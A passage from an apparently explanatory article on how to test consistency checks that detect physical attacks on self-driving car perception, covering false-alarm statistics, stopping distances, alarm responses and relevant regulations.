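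Errors in successive frames are rarely independent, though. Suppose 1% of objects, such as a sign half hidden by a branch, look odd in every frame, and the check flags each of the others at random in 4% of frames. The rate per frame is still about 5%, but the check flags 1% of objects five times in a row, because waiting removes only the random errors.

A strict rule also misses attacks that flicker. If the check flags an attacked sign in 60% of frames, independently each time, it flags all five frames in a five-frame window only 8% of the time. Requiring three flagged frames out of five raises the detection rate to 68%. If random errors occur independently in 5% of frames, this looser rule would raise a false alarm in 0.12% of windows.

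Requiring two checks to agree has a similar limit. If each has a false positive rate p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both raise a false alarm with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 5%, this is 0.25% if the errors are independent but 1.7% if their correlation is 0.3. Bad weather is one reason to expect a correlation. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on simulated approaches to a stop sign and found that poor light, for example from fog or a low sun, harmed their performance most.

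Requiring two checks to agree before raising an alarm also makes evasion easier, because the attacker has to fool only one of them. If each check independently misses 10% of attacks, together they miss 19% under this rule. The rule doesn't work for checks that cover different attacks. For example, if a second model still finds a sign that an attack has hidden from the first, PercepGuard can never confirm the alarm.

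### Choosing what to count

A test of a consistency check should begin by specifying the unit of measurement, since the same check can have very different error rates per frame and per track. Suppose it flags 0.1% of benign frames and a typical track has 60 frames. If the errors are independent, about 6% of tracks get at least one false alarm. If the errors all come from a few odd objects that are flagged in every frame of their tracks, only 0.1% of tracks do.

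Rates are probably most useful when measured per encounter, meaning one approach to a sign, light or road user, from when it comes into range until the car has passed it. Drivers experience alarms by encounter, and this unit also counts a hidden sign, which has no track. Per-frame rates still help explain why a check fails.

The next step is to measure false alarms on ordinary drives. If a test produces no false alarms in n independent encounters, the true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a team needs 30,000 encounters without a false alarm, which takes 150 hours at 200 encounters an hour. Repeated drives past the same signs count for less, because their errors aren't independent.

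The drives must include rare scenes, and the team should report the results for these separately. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves roadworks, a school bus or a crossing guard, and the check wrongly flags 60% of them. Those flags alone produce an overall false positive rate of 0.06%, six times the target. An average over recordings with few such scenes would not show this.

Simulation can supply combinations of conditions that are hard to find on the road. At NIST, the American standards institute, Vassilev and colleagues combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, which gave 972 scenarios. A second round added 1,056 more. The obstructions included trees, poles, pedestrians and a fire engine parked behind the sign. They tested detectors rather than consistency checks, but running a check on the same scenarios would show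 where it raises false alarms.

### Testing against attackers

The team should first test the check against attacks aimed only at the detector. These are quick to run, and a check that misses them needs no further testing. If the check passes, the team should test it against adaptive attackers who know both the check and its threshold.

For both kinds of attacker, the most informative figure is the share of all attempts that fool the detector without raising an alarm. A detection rate alone leaves out how often the attack works.

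The team should also vary the strength of the attack. Chen and colleagues tested changes of 1 to 16 levels out of 255. Larger changes made both models less accurate but also made the check better at telling attacked images from clean ones. The attack most likely to evade the check may therefore be the weakest one that still affects the car's driving, and a test at only the strongest setting would miss it.

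### On the road, at several distances and speeds

Printed attacks behave differently at different distances, so one average for a whole approach isn't enough. In their 2023 study of braking, Wang and colleagues divided the last 45 m before a stop sign into nine bands and used at least 400 video frames to calculate each detection rate. They moved the camera along the lane, as a car would travel, with the sign at the roadside. Earlier studies had moved the camera straight towards the sign.

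In tests of one published attack, a YOLO v5 detector missed the attacked sign in 0.3% of frames at 15 to 20 m and 96% at 30 to 35 m. But it also missed a clean sign in 48% of frames at 30 to 35 m, so a fair test needs the same measurements without the attack.

The check receives less evidence when the car moves faster. At 20 frames a second, a car takes about 45 frames to cross a 5 m band at 5 mph, but only seven or eight at 30 mph. A check that needs five frames therefore has many chances in each band during a slow test, but hardly more than one at a normal speed.

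A few real drives can also show how far to trust a simulator. Shen and colleagues compared detections of an attacked stop sign in simulation with those in 20 real drives and found an average correlation of 0.75. They consider this sufficient for evaluating such attacks, but it leaves almost half the variance in the real results unexplained. It seems reasonable to use simulation to cover many conditions and real drives to confirm the results in the important ones.

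### Whether the alarm comes in time

An alarm about a stop sign is useful only if the car can still stop. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance in metres as

stopping distance = (s × r)/3.6 + s²/(250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph with a reaction time of one second, the car needs 25.8 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.7 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). At 25 mph on a dry road, it needs 19.8 m. For comparison, they cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for self-driving cars in California.

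The dry-road figure implies a deceleration of about 7.2 m/s², which is hard braking, although they describe this as a comfortable stop. The car would need about 40 m to stop at 3.4 m/s², the gentler of two rates that Wang and colleagues tested.

Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign from the main detector while a second model still finds it, and the check waits for five frames of disagreement before raising an alarm. At 20 frames a second, this takes a quarter of a second, in which the car travels 3.4 m. For the car to stop in time, the disagreement must therefore begin at least 29 m from the stop line on a dry road with hard braking, 43 m with gentle braking and 54 m on a wet road.

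That is possible only if the second model can find the sign from far enough away. Wang and colleagues found that YOLO v5 detected an untouched sign in 89% of frames at 25 to 30 m, 52% at 30 to 35 m, 25% at 35 to 40 m and none beyond 40 m. If the second model does equally well and its misses are independent, it meets a rule requiring the sign in all five of the last useful frames 57% of the time, and a rule requiring three of the five 99% of the time. On the wet road, the model can't find the sign early enough under either rule, so the car would have to drive more slowly or get the sign's location from a map.

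Vassilev and colleagues also require the detectors' average confidence to reach 75% before the car comes within stopping distance of the sign, and to stay at or above that level, because a car that stops detecting the sign after it starts to brake may release the brakes. A test of a consistency check should likewise record whether the alarm, and the car's response to it, lasts until the car has stopped.

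### Measuring what the car does

The last stage of the test is to run the whole car, or a simulation of it, with its tracker, planner and brakes. Researchers had rarely done this by 2022, when Shen and colleagues found system-level tests in only 25% of the attacks and defences they surveyed, and in only 7% of the attacks on camera-based object detection. They cite an estimate that an attack can fool the detector in up to 98% of frames and still not affect the tracker.

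The car's settings can change the result as much as the attack does. Wang and colleagues tested one attack at 35 mph with different tracker settings and braking rates. The car never crossed the stop line when it could brake at 6.0 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², it crossed the line in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another.

Shen and colleagues measure how often the car stops, how often it crosses the line and how far it goes over. A test of a consistency check also needs to measure the harm the check causes on ordinary drives, for example by counting unnecessary hard stops. Testers can then compare the car with and without the check, both under attack and in normal traffic.

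For example, suppose the check reduces the share of attacked stop signs that the car drives past from 70% to 10%, but causes five unnecessary hard stops in 10,000 ordinary encounters. If one encounter in 10,000 is under attack, the check causes about eight hard stops for each violation it prevents. That might be acceptable on a quiet street but not on a motorway. If only one encounter in 10 million is under attack, the check causes over 8,000 hard stops for each violation it prevents, which is hard to justify anywhere.

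Testing how the vehicle drives can also show that a correct alarm had no benefit. For example, HUDSON flagged most false stop signs, but its decision was usually to stop anyway.

### Why published detection rates can't be ranked

Papers on consistency checks measure different things, and some don't report a detection rate. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* describes a countermeasure against projected images with a worst-case equal error rate of 5%, meaning that at one threshold it misses 5% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of benign cases.

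| Work | Published result | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ROC-AUC of up to 0.999 | Digitally altered images, averaged over all thresholds |
| Man and colleagues | 96% of attacks detected | Screens and projections that had already caused a false label |
| Muller and colleagues | Changes 30 times stronger needed | The extra effort for an adaptive attacker, compared with earlier attacks on trackers |
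| *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* | Equal error rate of 5% | Projected images, at the threshold where both error rates are equal |

No formula converts one of these results into another. A check that forces attackers to make changes 30 times stronger might catch nearly all practical attacks or very few, depending on how strong a change a sticker can make.

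Two detection rates aren't comparable if the false positive rates differ. Suppose check A catches 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%, and check B catches 90% with a false positive rate of 0.01%. If one object in 10,000 is under attack, about 0.2% of A's alarms are real, compared with 47% of B's. If the check can apply the brakes, B is a much better choice, even though its detection rate is lower.

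The result also depends on which attacks the calculation includes. Some teams count every attempt, while others count only attacks that fooled the detector, or only objects the detector had labelled correctly beforehand.

A fair comparison would run all the checks on the same drives, with the same detector and a false positive rate fixed in advance, and design a new adaptive attack for each check. Shen and colleagues likewise consider driving results comparable only if they come from the same scenario and the metric is calculated the same way. They built a shared simulation platform, PASS, partly to make results comparable.

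### What the car should do after an alarm

An alarm shows that two pieces of evidence conflict, but not whether either is right. The best response depends on which mistake would be worse and how much time is left.

Correcting the label is the quickest response and affects other traffic least when the correction is right. It is also the riskiest if the check is wrong, because a false alarm then replaces a correct label, as with PhySense. It would be safer for the car to accept a correction that makes it more cautious, such as restoring a missing stop sign, but require further evidence for one that makes it less cautious, such as ignoring a stop sign. The car would then sometimes stop unnecessarily at false signs.

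The car can fall back on a map, which a sticker can't alter, but the map won't show temporary signs or the colour of a traffic light. The car can also fall back on a sign it has already stored, but if it misread that sign the first time, the error persists. A sensible precaution would be to store each new sign provisionally until the check has examined it.

Slowing down is often the best first response when the cause is unclear. By the formula above, a car on a dry road needs 14.5 m to stop from 20 mph, compared with 25.8 m from 30 mph. At the lower speed it also receives 50% more frames per metre, so the check has more evidence before the car reaches the junction. A false alarm delays the car by a few seconds. On a fast road, even slowing a little can surprise the driver behind, so the car should slow gradually.

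Handing control to the driver takes too long for most alarms about a nearby sign. Vassilev and colleagues cite reaction times of up to 8 seconds when a self-driving system disengages, and a car at 30 mph travels 107 m in 8 seconds. Drivers are also likely to start ignoring a warning that is false ten times an hour. A handover makes more sense for a persistent problem, such as camera readings that repeatedly conflict with the map.

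A car with no driver may call a remote operator instead. According to Shen and colleagues, the operator usually takes over only after the vehicle has reached a safe state, so the vehicle must handle the first few seconds alone. They add that someone could attack the remote connection.

Stopping is the right response if the car may be about to enter a junction against a red light or hit a person. But stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, and a car stopped across a junction can block an ambulance. More severe responses should therefore require stronger evidence. A single disagreement might justify saving the images and running another model, several frames of disagreement might justify slowing down, and a hard stop should require evidence from another source, such as a map or radar.

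### How an attacker could provoke alarms

If every alarm makes the car brake, someone can stop the car by making two pieces of evidence disagree, without having to make the detector report a pedestrian or a stop sign. Ordinary objects can cause such a disagreement. For example, an umbrella often set off VOGUES.

Provoking an alarm may be easier than creating a convincing obstacle. Zhang and colleagues describe how a false vehicle created with lasers could cause hard braking. An attacker could make it appear within 5 m of the car, but this is still difficult against modern lidar. They consider it more feasible to make a moving false vehicle appear further away and persist over several frames until the car predicts a collision. If the car brakes hard at any alarm, the false vehicle needs to be neither close nor persistent, because a brief disagreement about a distant object would be enough.

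The attacker may also want something other than a crash. Shen and colleagues describe attacks that leave a self-driving car stuck and block the traffic behind it. They also class making a system fall back to human operators as an attack on availability, meaning the system's ability to keep providing reliable output. None of the attacks in their survey aimed to reduce availability. Drivers could also respond to repeated alarms by switching the check off, which would help someone planning a different attack.

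The best protection is to limit what an alarm can do by itself. If it can only slow the car at 1.5 m/s² for two seconds, a car travelling at 30 mph slows to about 23 mph, which an attentive driver behind can match. The car could still brake harder when its other systems detect an obstacle. An alarm should also never cancel emergency braking for a pedestrian, or an attacker could trigger an alarm to cause a collision.

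When alarms repeat at the same place, it would be safer for a car to keep responding gently and report the location than to ignore them. If the car ignored repeated alarms, an attacker might set off a few harmless ones before the real attack. If many cars raise an alarm at one spot, someone can inspect it.

Designers can test for unnecessary braking by placing unusual but harmless objects beside a closed road and recording how often and how hard the car brakes. Tests that count only missed attacks can't reveal this problem, since the detector's output may be correct throughout.

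### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity, and the European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must have a system for managing cyber risks and must assess the risks to each type of vehicle. It must also take measures to detect and prevent cyber-attacks, monitor for them and provide data for investigating them. It must report on this monitoring to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation doesn't apply to cars sold in the United States, which doesn't use this approval system.

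The regulation doesn't require consistency checks or set a detection rate. Its list of threats mainly covers servers, communications, software and tampering with the vehicle. The list includes manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but the example is a magnet that interferes with a gearbox sensor. The regulation doesn't make clear whether a sticker on a road sign, which never touches the car, counts as a cyber-attack.

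ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality. It addresses systems that have no fault but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a camera that misreads a sign in low sun. Manufacturers who follow it look for conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which a separate engineering standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers.

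A misread sign can therefore fall under either set of rules, depending on whether sunlight or a sticker caused the misreading. It makes sense for a manufacturer to test a consistency check under both sets at once, and to treat an unnecessary stop caused by the check as a safety problem under ISO 21448.

### Whether manufacturers use such checks

There is little public evidence that production cars run consistency checks designed to detect attacks. The clearest sign of commercial interest is the two-model check by Chen and colleagues, who all work for Qualcomm, which supplies chips to car manufacturers. They don't say that any customer uses it.

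Limited computing power may be one obstacle. Of the eight defence papers that Shen and colleagues reviewed in 2022, four described methods that added little or no delay, but only two described methods that needed little extra computing power. Most of the methods also required the manufacturer to train another model. Chips have become faster since then, but a check still has to share them with the car's other functions.

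Outsiders can't easily tell whether production cars use consistency checks, because the software is closed. Wang and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in America in 2023 offered sign recognition with a windscreen camera. A hidden consistency check could explain why some attacks failed in their road tests, but so could sign memory, different training data or a detector unlike the ones the attackers used.

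Many speed-limit assistants combine the camera's reading with a map, which is probably the closest thing to a consistency check in ordinary cars. This could catch a 30 sign misread as an 80, provided the map is current and the car doesn't automatically use the camera's reading when the two disagree.
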